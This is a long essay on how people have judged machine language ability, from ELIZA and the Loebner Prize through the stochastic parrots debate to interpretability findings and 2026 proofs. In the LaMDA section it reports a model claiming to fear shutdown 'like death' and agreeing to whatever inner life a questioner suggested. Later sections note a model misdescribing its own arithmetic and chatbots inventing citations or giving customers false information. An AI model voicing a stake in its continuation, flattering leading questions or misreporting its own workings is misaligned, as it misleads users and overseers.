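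Shieber, a computer scientist who had served as a referee, wrote that anyone familiar with ELIZA could easily spot the tricks in Weintraub's program. It picked up keywords and repeated the judge's sentences with the pronouns swapped, often badly. It couldn't cope with "aren't you?" at the end of a question. Shieber thought it did well partly because people readily find meaning in nonsense, as readers of horoscopes do, and partly because of its topic. The program was supposed to be whimsical, so irrelevant replies were in keeping with the topic, an advantage he called "parry's finesse", after Colby's program.

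The rules also made the programs harder to expose. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both. The scoring may also have caused an error or two. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two people, and equipment failures left exactly two, so a judge who mistook a person for a program had to count at least one program as human.

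Shieber's main objection was that the prize rewarded the wrong work. He imagined a prize founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Because the contest is held every year, nobody has time to invent the wing, and entrants build bigger springs instead. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress.

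This was a dig at Robert Epstein, the contest's organiser, who had said after the event that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Epstein was generalising from six programs, written almost entirely by amateurs, to a field whose researchers had mostly stayed away. Shieber agreed that the contestants were poor, but he didn't conclude that later programs would be poor too. He thought progress lay in many small research results, some of which might one day lead to a dramatic demonstration of apparently intelligent behaviour, at a time nobody could predict.

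Some of the judges made a different comparison, having tried ELIZA during their selection interviews. More than one said afterwards that it had raised their expectations and that the contest programs were a disappointment.

In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner replied that he had wanted to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying it. He said his contest was the first formal attempt, though Colby's experiment arguably came earlier. The organisers lifted the restrictions on topics and trick questions in 1995, but the winners were still unimpressive. According to the lecture slides *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, later wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". He thought the test inadequate because it depended only on fooling people, and Weizenbaum had already found how easy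 that could be.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, made headlines in June 2014 when the University of Reading announced that it had passed the Turing test at an event in London. A third of the judges had taken it for a human after five-minute conversations. The organisers based their 30 percent pass mark on Turing's prediction that by the year 2000, an average questioner would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. Turing was forecasting progress and didn't say that a machine reaching that level would be intelligent. Goostman's supposed age and nationality also excused its gaps in knowledge and awkward English, much as a second-grader's age had excused one of the programs in 1991.

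### A rule of thumb that worked

Someone who followed these contests could have learned to assume that a keyword had triggered even a good reply and that an unexpected question would expose the program. This was a good rule for the chatbots of the period, because people had written most of the replies in advance and a program had little to offer on subjects they hadn't anticipated. A few lines of gibberish or a repeated question were often enough to show this.

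The rule also fitted the chatbots people were likely to meet. Serious language researchers generally built systems for narrow tasks, such as answering questions about a database, and did not enter general chatbots in contests. Simple methods often did better even in narrow tasks. Shieber reported that entrants in a series of government-sponsored contests on extracting information from text were moving towards keyword-spotting and templates, because these scored better in the short run.

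Judges could go wrong by relying on firm ideas about what people can do. In 1991, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human participant discussing Shakespeare, for a program. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

The rule worked because of how these chatbots produced their replies. Neither the rule nor the years of failed contestants were evidence about a program that produced its replies in some other way. A person who remembered that chatbots are tricks but had forgotten why would have no way of knowing when the rule had stopped applying.

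### Who named the two effects

Writers credit both Hofstadter and the sociologist Sherry Turkle with naming the ELIZA effect. Hofstadter didn't claim to have invented the name. In the 1995 chapter from which Harkness took extracts, he describes the illusion as "generally known as" the Eliza effect. A Boing Boing post on Weizenbaum says that Turkle coined the term to describe how people project their feelings onto objects and treat them as human, but this later attribution doesn't establish that she was first. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, labels *ELIZA effect* as usage from the "AI community". The term may well have circulated among researchers before either Hofstadter or Turkle used it in print, but who wrote it down first remains unsettled.

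The slang dictionary defines the term slightly differently, as the tendency to attach associations from past experience to a term. Its example is the plus sign. Nothing about the symbol suits it to addition, but people who see it in a programming language expect it to add.

Hofstadter had a similar worry about his fellow researchers. His chapter discusses a program that supposedly made an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. According to Hofstadter, the program had no concepts and no permanent knowledge about anything, but readers who see the words "heat" and "water" assume that it is dealing with those ideas. Experts could therefore make the same mistake as naive people chatting with a therapist program, in their case by reading too much into the labels in their own code.

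McCorduck, the historian who interviewed Weizenbaum in 1972, described the AI effect in her 1979 book, *Machines Who Think*. She wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had expressed a similar idea around 1970. Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

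McCorduck was describing how critics behaved, and other historians can check her description against what the critics wrote. Tesler's line is worded as a definition of intelligence. Anyone who took it seriously could never count a machine as intelligent, because each task a machine managed would no longer count as requiring intelligence. The version in Hofstadter's book is about what people call AI, and a program can lose that label merely because it has become ordinary software.

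### Voice assistants

In the 2010s, millions of people got voice assistants on their phones. Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Google and Microsoft followed with their own. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 people who had used a voice assistant regularly for at least a month, most of them Siri users.

All but one of the 14 had started by playing with the assistant, such as by asking it for jokes. It was good at these because its designers had written the answers in advance. Luger and Sellen think the jokes led people, especially those with less technical knowledge, to expect similar cleverness elsewhere, which they didn't find. Most users made up their minds after an important task had failed between two and six times. "I thought no, you're always going to be rubbish," said one, a magazine editor. Users then kept the assistant for basic jobs such as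 setting reminders and checking the weather. One man tried several times to get Siri to book cinema tickets, then gave up.

Users also changed how they talked to the assistant. They began with ordinary sentences, then dropped words until only the important ones remained. One woman had worked out that the assistant was searching for keywords and "doesn't care what you say around it". ELIZA had also searched for keywords in what people typed.

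These users' low expectations were mostly justified, because the assistants often misheard them, lost track of the conversation between requests, and fell back on a web search when they couldn't handle a request. Lowering expectations after several failures isn't anchoring, and the interviews, conducted in 2014 and 2015, can't show how the same people would have judged a much better system. The group was also small, mostly British and mostly male. Because Luger and Sellen recruited regular users, they didn't hear from people who had abandoned their assistants.

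The retreat to simple tasks makes improvement harder to notice. Half of the users said they didn't know what their assistant could do. Those who knew about software updates thought it now recognised their voices better, but often wondered whether they were imagining it. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) report from earlier research that people's ideas of how voice assistants work tend to stay simple over time, probably because a voice can't easily list everything a user might ask for. Someone who stopped trying to book cinema tickets in 2015 and asked only about the weather from then on would have no occasion to discover that the assistant could now book them.

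## GPT-3 and the stochastic parrots debate, 2019–2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion. Both had learned from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and could continue almost anything a user typed. The old objection that a programmer had written the good replies in advance did not apply to them. Two linguists offered a different argument that the models understood nothing.

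### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), whose initials stand for natural language understanding. They separate the form of language, which is the words on the page or the sounds in the air, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, an intent being whatever a speaker is trying to get across, usually about something outside language:

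M ⊆ E × I

Understanding a sentence means working out the intent that someone is using it to convey. Listeners do this using what they know about the language, the speaker and the world, and none of that knowledge is in the expressions themselves. A language model's training data contains only expressions, so the model has no way to learn how they connect to intents, however many it sees.

Their illustration is better known than their argument. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

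Small talk goes well, because such messages are mostly sociable and B has sent many like them. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar words in them, so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because A has supplied the meaning. Finally a bear attacks A, who has nothing but some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. Here, Bender and Koller argue, the octopus fails, because useful advice requires knowing what the words refer to. (The man in Searle's Chinese room, by contrast, never gives a wrong answer.)

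They tried the emergency on a public demonstration of GPT-2. One of its replies to the person facing a bear with some sticks was "You're not going to get away with this!" They also gave it sums such as three plus five, which it got wrong or didn't answer. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay about the dispute, quotes their conclusion that simple arithmetic was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2 and, we would argue, any pure LM".

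That prediction was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3 was a pure language model in their sense, trained only on text. OpenAI had reported in May that, given a few worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in a test and about 80 percent of three-digit ones, though only about a quarter of four-digit ones. The blogger Gwern Branwen then tried Bender and Koller's own prompts. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, GPT-3 answered the sums correctly and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

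According to the essay, this doesn't settle much. Someone who has to work that hard to get advice is hardly being helped, and roughly repeating what the National Park Service recommends isn't the same as coping with something new, which the bear represented. The essay also points out that Bender and Koller's argument strictly predicts little. They claimed that a system trained only on form would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, but they didn't specify the test, so no single success can refute the claim.

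But the GPT-2 results were weak evidence on their side too. GPT-2 was trained to continue web text the way it usually continues, which the essay notes is a different task from giving true or helpful answers. A web page that begins with someone shouting about a bear is probably a story, and a threat is a plausible next line in a story. GPT-2 may have been able to give better advice even though it continued the text with a threat.

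The argument is weakest where it moves from what the data contains to what a system can learn from it. People write about the world, so the patterns in their writing partly reflect patterns in the world. Someone who has never seen Naples can work out from enough timetables and travel stories that it is nearer to Rome than to Oslo. The octopus also has much less to learn from than GPT-3, since it has overheard only two people.

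Bender and Koller conceded that a model could learn some meaning if its training included more than plain text, such as pairs of sentences labeled for whether one follows from the other. This concession has become more important since, because developers now also train models on pictures, on people's ratings of the models' answers, and on whether their code ran or their solution was correct. Few chatbots in use in 2026 were trained on plain text alone, which is the case the argument was about.

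### The parrot

Bender took up the argument again in a paper with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Google tried to get Gebru's name taken off the paper. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* recounts that, after she refused, the company fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper. Google maintained that she had resigned. The dispute made the paper famous before most people could read it.

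In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Much of the paper concerns the energy used in training, the people climate change hurts first, and undocumented web data that overrepresents some groups' views, rather than whether models understand language. They compared a language model to a stochastic parrot, meaning one governed by chance, in a section on why readers find the output coherent. A model, they wrote, haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

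People who cite the phrase may have any of three claims in mind. Bender, Gebru and colleagues plainly made the first, that language models have no access to meaning. They cited the 2020 argument and added that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Denying that there is any model of the world behind the text goes further than denying that the language model has intentions. The training data alone can't show whether a network contains something like a model of the world, because that depends on what happens inside the network. *Against LLM reductionism* makes the same objection more generally: we know that developers trained these systems to predict text, but not that predicting text is all that goes on inside them.

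"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also claimed that fluent text misleads readers, which is the ELIZA effect on a larger scale. People form a picture of whoever wrote the words they are reading, even when the writer is a program. One of the paper's examples is GPT-3's biography of the Russian mercenary commander Dmitry Utkin, which is detailed and well organised but wrong. It gives him a seat in parliament that he never held. Another is the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after automatic translation turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so readers had no warning of the mistake, as awkward wording might have given them.

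The remaining claim, that there is a ceiling on what such models can do, is much harder to find in the paper. Bender, Gebru and colleagues accepted that language models were beating one test of language understanding after another. They complained that the models "cheat", which is different from predicting that the models will fail, and worried that researchers chasing high scores might get no nearer to machines that understand language.

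"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" borrows an argument from the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones about what researchers assume when they use the probabilities of words as a substitute for meaning. The paper says her conclusions still hold, although she was mostly thinking of n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Conclusions about what a program can do after looking back five words wouldn't transfer safely to one that can look back over several pages, but her argument doesn't depend on how far back the program looks. The reasoning is disputable, and it may look like an old judgment carried over to a new kind of system, but there is no need to explain it by anchoring.

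### How the ceiling got into the phrase

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad social and technical critique, and became a misconception when people detached it from that critique and used it as a complete account of what the systems are. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* blames the original paper's title, since most people take only a few words from any paper. Both are right that people now use the phrase to claim more than the paper did. A person who says in 2026 that a chatbot is "just a stochastic parrot" usually means that it can only repeat or recombine what it has read, and will get anything else wrong.

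Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell have tried to narrow the phrase's meaning again. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports in a comment that Mitchell has distinguished language models from "AI systems", which she says are not stochastic parrots. In a 2026 interview summarised in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender said she had never meant the phrase as an insult or as a label for all AI.

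Bender also bears some of the blame. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to shaking a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is a false claim about performance. A Magic 8 Ball's answers don't depend on the question, so it would get about 25 out of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions right, and leading models were already doing far better than that on difficult science questions. She may instead have meant that models aren't trained for truth, so true sentences are a by-product.

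In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, the slides for the same lecture, Bender (2024) described how older chatbots matched an expected range of requests to particular actions. She counted it in their favour that users could tell fairly clearly what they did. Language models reply to anything, which she considers worse. She knows exactly how the new systems differ from the old and objects to that difference, so it would be a mistake to attribute her criticism to memories of ELIZA.

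Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered the paper on Twitter with "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Tyson reports in *LLM?* that Bender thinks he totally missed the point. He did miss the argument about meaning, which depends on people having intentions and a shared world. But his joke is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a simple description of a mechanism determines what it can achieve. A brain can be described as cells passing on electrical signals, and nobody could infer from that description that its owner can play the violin.

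### Grape juice and the English Channel

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tested GPT-3 to find its limits. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague typed in their examples. They published the results in MIT Technology Review in August 2020 under the headline "GPT-3, Bloviator".

In one of Marcus and Davis's examples, GPT-3 had to continue a story in which you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine. You try to smell it, but you have a cold, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 wrote that you drink it and added, "You are now dead." In another example, a lawyer due in court finds that his suit trousers are stained, but he has a clean and expensive bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wore the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had no idea what it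 was talking about and couldn't be trusted to reason about food, clothes or anything else in daily life.

By their own count, GPT-3 succeeded on 71 of 157 examples, failed on 70, and gave flawed answers to 16. They had made up the examples to find weaknesses, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use. The examples were also odd. One described a very thirsty person who can't smell and has a drink with something added to it. These details are typical of stories about poisoning, so the drinker's death was a fairly reasonable way to continue the text.

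In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, who had written the standard account of the ELIZA effect in 1995, described in The Economist some nonsensical questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. In reply to another question, it said that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

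A different prompt changed the result. In July 2020, after an earlier set of silly questions had circulated, the researcher Nick Cammarata told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions, and it began to do so. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, gave a similar instruction before Hofstadter's questions, and GPT-3 dismissed the impossible ones and answered ordinary ones normally. Its training had evidently enabled it to tell them apart. Without the instruction, it treated the question about the bridge as the start of a document in which somebody answers questions about bridges.

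This refutes the strong version of Hofstadter's conclusion, that nothing in the system distinguished sense from nonsense. But it doesn't excuse the product, because a user who asks a sincere but confused question won't think to add a warning about confused questions, and will get a date stated as fact. Marcus and Davis had already made a similar point in 2020, that somebody can often find a wording that works but nobody knows in advance which one will. They are right about reliability, but elicitation (the prompts, settings and tools used to get a model to perform a task) can still show that an ability exists. If the ability appears only sometimes, that is poor evidence of a limit on what the model can do, because developers can train it to use the ability more often.

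### Do bigger models stop making silly mistakes?

In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that critics of language models were repeating a cycle. A company releases a model that does something impressive. A critic, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks that it fails and says they need real intelligence, which pattern-matching can't provide. A year or two later, a bigger pattern-matcher does them, and the critic finds slightly harder tasks. Alexander tested newer models on questions that Marcus had published as failures of older ones and found that most of the failures had gone.

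He inferred that a mistake by one model is weak evidence about what the whole approach can do, and that larger models would keep fixing such mistakes. In a follow-up he added that people can also seem unable to reason when they are just unused to the question. In the 1930s, for example, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told Uzbek villagers that all bears in the far north are white, then asked what colour the bears were in a certain northern town. Some replied that they had never been there and couldn't say, but this doesn't show that they were incapable of logic.

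The record supports Alexander about the mistakes. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, questions about grape juice and walking across the English Channel no longer reliably caused a leading model to make mistakes, even without a special prompt. He was less clearly right about the cause. The version of GPT-3 available in 2022 had extra training in following instructions but, as far as outsiders could tell, was no larger than the 2020 version. Later models learned from pictures, tools, and practice on problems with checkable answers, so their successes can't show what size alone would have achieved. Marcus had long argued that scaling up would not be enough without new ideas, and some of these additions are new ideas. However, they are not the symbolic reasoning machinery he had recommended, and the models still have a system that predicts text at their centre.

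Once a magazine publishes a model's failure and explains the right answer, both can end up in the next model's training data. That model might learn that adding grape juice to a drink is harmless and still predict that a teaspoon of apple juice would kill the drinker. New variations are therefore a better test than the published questions. Alexander's bet partly avoided this problem because it was about pictures that nobody had drawn yet, such as a raven in a library with a key in its mouth. He claimed victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures, and won in 2025.

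Marcus, Davis and Hofstadter tested GPT-3 itself and reported real faults, so they were not judging it by an old chatbot. If anything, they relied too heavily on GPT-3, treating one model's results in one year as a guide to what its successors could never do. People can make this mistake about future models even when their beliefs about the current one are accurate.

### Lemoine and LaMDA

In the same month as Hofstadter's article, the ELIZA effect became front-page news. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had been testing LaMDA, an unreleased conversational language model, for hateful speech. He came to believe that it was sentient. The Washington Post told his story on 11 June 2022, and Lemoine published a long interview with the model the same day.

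LaMDA wrote to Lemoine that it was afraid of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death for me". It also wrote that spending time with friends and family made it happy, although it had neither. Lemoine had compiled the interview from several sessions and edited his own questions. In one, he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked whether this was true, and LaMDA answered that it was.

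The writer Janelle Shane tested how much that agreement meant by asking GPT-3 much the same questions, but about being a squirrel instead of being sentient. It confirmed that it was a squirrel. An interviewed person might also be too agreeable, but few would agree to something so plainly false. If a model will describe any inner life that the questions suggest, its description is no evidence that the inner life exists.

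Google said that its reviewers had found no evidence for Lemoine's claim and plenty against it. It suspended him for breaking confidentiality and fired him in July. Bender told the Post that we have machines that generate words mindlessly but "haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". Gebru and Mitchell wrote in the same newspaper that they had warned Google about this. Critics compared Lemoine with ELIZA's users. The comparison fits him better than it fits Weizenbaum's secretary, who only asked for privacy, because he claimed, based on what the program typed, that it was a person.

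Some critics then claimed more than the case allowed. In a post called "Nonsense on Stilts", Marcus wrote that neither LaMDA nor GPT-3 was "remotely intelligent" and that both only matched patterns. Lemoine's error was about whether LaMDA had feelings, which has no bearing on whether it could summarise a contract or fix a program. A reader who concluded that LaMDA couldn't do much because it wasn't sentient would have made the opposite mistake. Five months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people found that a system of this type was useful.

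### Hofstadter changes his mind

A year after publishing GPT-3's nonsensical answer to a question about fried eggs, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview that he had been wrong. He said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had always expected machines to take a very long time, perhaps centuries, to rival human intelligence. Now he thought they might soon surpass it, and the prospect frightened and depressed him.

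He gave two kinds of reason. Machines had kept doing things that he hadn't expected of them for a long time: winning at chess, then at Go, then translating between languages, and then, with GPT-4, conversing about nearly anything. He was also astonished at the kind of machine that was doing it. To choose each word, a language model passes signals through its layers in one direction only. Hofstadter's theory of the mind, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and later books, relies on loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself, and he hadn't thought that anything without them could get so far. (There is a loop of a sort, because the model reads each word it has produced before choosing the next.)

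Hofstadter's change of mind is good evidence that he was not anchored to his experience of older programs. He had spent decades warning people not to read too much into programs and had published a strongly worded verdict on GPT-3, yet he gave it up within about a year, when a better system appeared. The change is weaker evidence about GPT-4, since an expert's surprise depends on his theory as well as on the machine, and Hofstadter's theory may have been wrong about loops. He also remained willing to criticize GPT-4. In July 2023 he complained in The Atlantic that an essay it had written in his voice, explaining why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was empty and nothing like him.

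### Looking inside

Tests like Hofstadter's examine only a model's output. Researchers who wanted to show that models were more than parrots also began to look for a representation of the world inside the network. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Meta's Llama-2 and recorded the activity of its internal units. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple equation that predicted each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. The predictions formed a recognisable map of the world.

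Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, answered that such maps are too easy to get. They took a table of places with deliberately blurred coordinates, mixed in a lot of random data, and passed it through a small untrained network. A linear probe on that network also produced a rough map, though nobody would say that an untrained network understands geography. Their network had an easier task than Llama-2, because its input included the blurred coordinates, whereas Llama-2 received only names and must have got the locations from its training. But they did establish that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

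A better experiment is to change the activity and see what happens to the output. Researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it for a rhyming couplet whose first line was about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers had found patterns of activity that correspond to particular words and ideas, and the one for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. When they suppressed that pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Over 25 poems, inserting a new word this way worked about 70 percent of the time.

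So the model had chosen the rhyming word in advance and written the line to lead up to it. This is hard to reconcile with "haphazardly stitching together". The model still produces one word at a time, but each word can depend on one planned for several places ahead. However, rhyme is a matter of form, and Bender and Koller never denied that models could master form.

Another result from the same work bears more directly on whether a language model has a model of the world. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model was combining two facts, and the first affected the answer. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had written that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, and this result is evidence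 against that claim, at least for geography. A defender can reply that the Texas pattern only encodes relations among words and that nothing connects it to the actual place. The two sides would then agree about what the network does but disagree about what counts as reference. The Anthropic researchers also reported that their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the result doesn't show that every answer comes from such clear steps.

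To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out its last digit, and then combined the results. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as a schoolbook would. It can add, but its account of how it adds comes from text about how people do it. The experiment supports doubts about whether chatbots can report their reasoning, but not about whether they can reason.

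### Proofs

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They proved that, with a smooth outside force, the equations can produce infinite speeds. In November, according to Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. All three proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line.

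This is unusually good evidence against a ceiling, because the reader contributes so little. The octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" seemed meaningful because A was willing to find sense in it, whereas a proof checker rejects a proof with one bad step, however fluent the rest is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem, but that is a much smaller job. Luck doesn't explain the result either. If a proof had 100 steps and a model had an even chance of getting each one right, it would get all of them right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so 10,000 agents would need to make about 10²⁶ attempts each.

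The systems also could not have copied proofs that nobody had written, though they may have had help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if he is right, turning a promising method into a finished proof takes more than repetition. TIME quotes Bender as saying that anyone who hopes a system will pick up things missing from its training data is "expecting magic". That is trivially true in one sense, but it is wrong in the sense that matters to someone deciding whether to give a chatbot a new problem, because a system can work out things that its data doesn't contain.

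The proofs are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because mathematics is the subject in which a system can get furthest on form alone. A proof's validity depends only on the rules for its symbols, so a clever octopus might do well at mathematics without ever seeing a coconut. The systems that found the proofs had also been trained on problems with checkable answers, and they worked in large teams with proof-checking software, so they were far from pure language models. The proofs therefore leave Bender and Koller's claim about systems trained only on form largely intact, apart from their remark about arithmetic, but the claim no longer helps predict what the systems people use can do.

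Lin bases his taxonomy on four distinctions, the first of which is between how developers train a model and the system they later put into use. He thinks people who call the system "just" a parrot confuse the two. His example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to a genetics database and scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The example shows that a person who knows only that the model predicts text can't tell whether the product will answer correctly. Lin doesn't claim that the model understands genetics, and looking things up in a database would hardly prove that it does.

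### What the critics still defend

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna restated the critique for general readers in *The AI Con* (2025). They describe "AI" as a marketing term for a jumble of technologies and chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text, and argue that readers supply whatever sense the text appears to make. They encourage people to ask what a product automates, how it was evaluated, and who gains from it, and to refuse it when the answers are bad.

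The critics' main defence against impressive results is that tests designed for people don't measure the same thing in machines. A lawyer who passes the bar exam has usually also learned to interview clients and read a contract, and a model that passes may have learned neither. In a March 2025 debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, Bender argued that a test only samples from the wider world outside it, and that extraordinary claims of understanding need evidence that companies do not hide (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). This is a good objection to exam scores. It has little force against a proof of an open problem, because mathematicians want the proof itself, not evidence of some other ability.

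Bubeck largely agreed about benchmarks. He thought people could judge understanding only by questioning a system at length, and suggested they ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something. That question is a sensible way to choose a chatbot, but it doesn't answer Bender, because books also help people understand things. Bubeck also expected that mathematicians wouldn't accept a machine's breakthrough until they could fully grasp it. Proof checkers have since made it possible to know a result is true well before anyone has grasped it.

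If access to meaning requires an intention to communicate with someone, no performance could refute the claim that models lack it, because a system could be right about everything without intending anything. Lin tries to settle this by separating functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from humanlike understanding, which involves a body and experience. He says current models have a good deal of the functional kind in some areas and none of the humanlike kind. The distinction is useful, and most of the dispute about meaning depends on which kind a speaker has in mind. But critics who mean the humanlike kind cannot use their claim to predict that models will perform badly, since no result could count against it.

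In the debate, Bender said that synthetic text looks like a quick solution in strained systems such as education, healthcare and the law, but is worse than nothing. That depends on how well it works. Lin describes two trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases. In the first, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by a negligible 2 points, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources. In the second, the doctors and the model worked separately before the model compared their conclusions, and the doctors scored 82 to 85 percent, against 75 percent with conventional resources. Written cases are easier to diagnose than real patients, and some uses of chatbots in medicine may well do harm, but finding out which ones requires trials and can't be done by arguing about form and meaning.

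The warning that fluent text misleads people has held up best. Lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, and the airline suggested to a tribunal that the chatbot might be responsible for its own actions. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had written in 2021 that synthetic text could enter conversations without anyone being accountable for it, and the airline's argument would have had that result. The tribunal held the airline liable.

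Better models don't remove this worry, because people may check less as the models improve. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and its suspicious users catch 90 percent of them, so two get through. A later model makes only 2 errors in 100 answers, but its users trust it and catch only 10 percent, so an average of 1.8 get through. The later model makes a tenth as many errors, but its users end up believing almost as many. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on how users respond to what they already know about a system.

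## Experiments on first impressions of AI systems

Several teams of researchers have given people the same AI system and changed only what they saw first or heard beforehand. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested anchoring most directly in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*. They gave university students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects, such as someone cutting a carrot. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff had followed certain rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapples. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. All 110 students in the analysis worked through the same rules, but about half saw the tool's strengths first and the rest saw its weaknesses first.

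Afterwards the students estimated how accurately the tool detected particular items. Those who had started with its weaknesses gave lower estimates for the things it did well, and were less sure of those estimates. The effect was modest, with order accounting for about 6 percent of the variation. Order made no detectable difference to estimates for the things the tool did badly, although simple anchoring would have led students who started with the strengths to overestimate its accuracy there. Nourani and colleagues suspect that neither group learned much about the weaknesses. To find what the tool had missed, students had to watch the videos it had listed as non-matches, usually the longer list.

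The students who saw the tool's weaknesses first also made fewer mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied less on the tool and more on their own observations.

The main weakness of the experiment is that students chose what to search for and which videos to watch. After a bad start, a student might have looked less carefully at what the tool could do, and a low estimate would then reflect missing evidence rather than anchoring. The two groups made similar numbers of searches, which is some evidence against this. But among the students whose version of the tool explained its answers, those who had started with the weaknesses said they used the explanations less. The task took only about 20 minutes, and the tool was not a chatbot.

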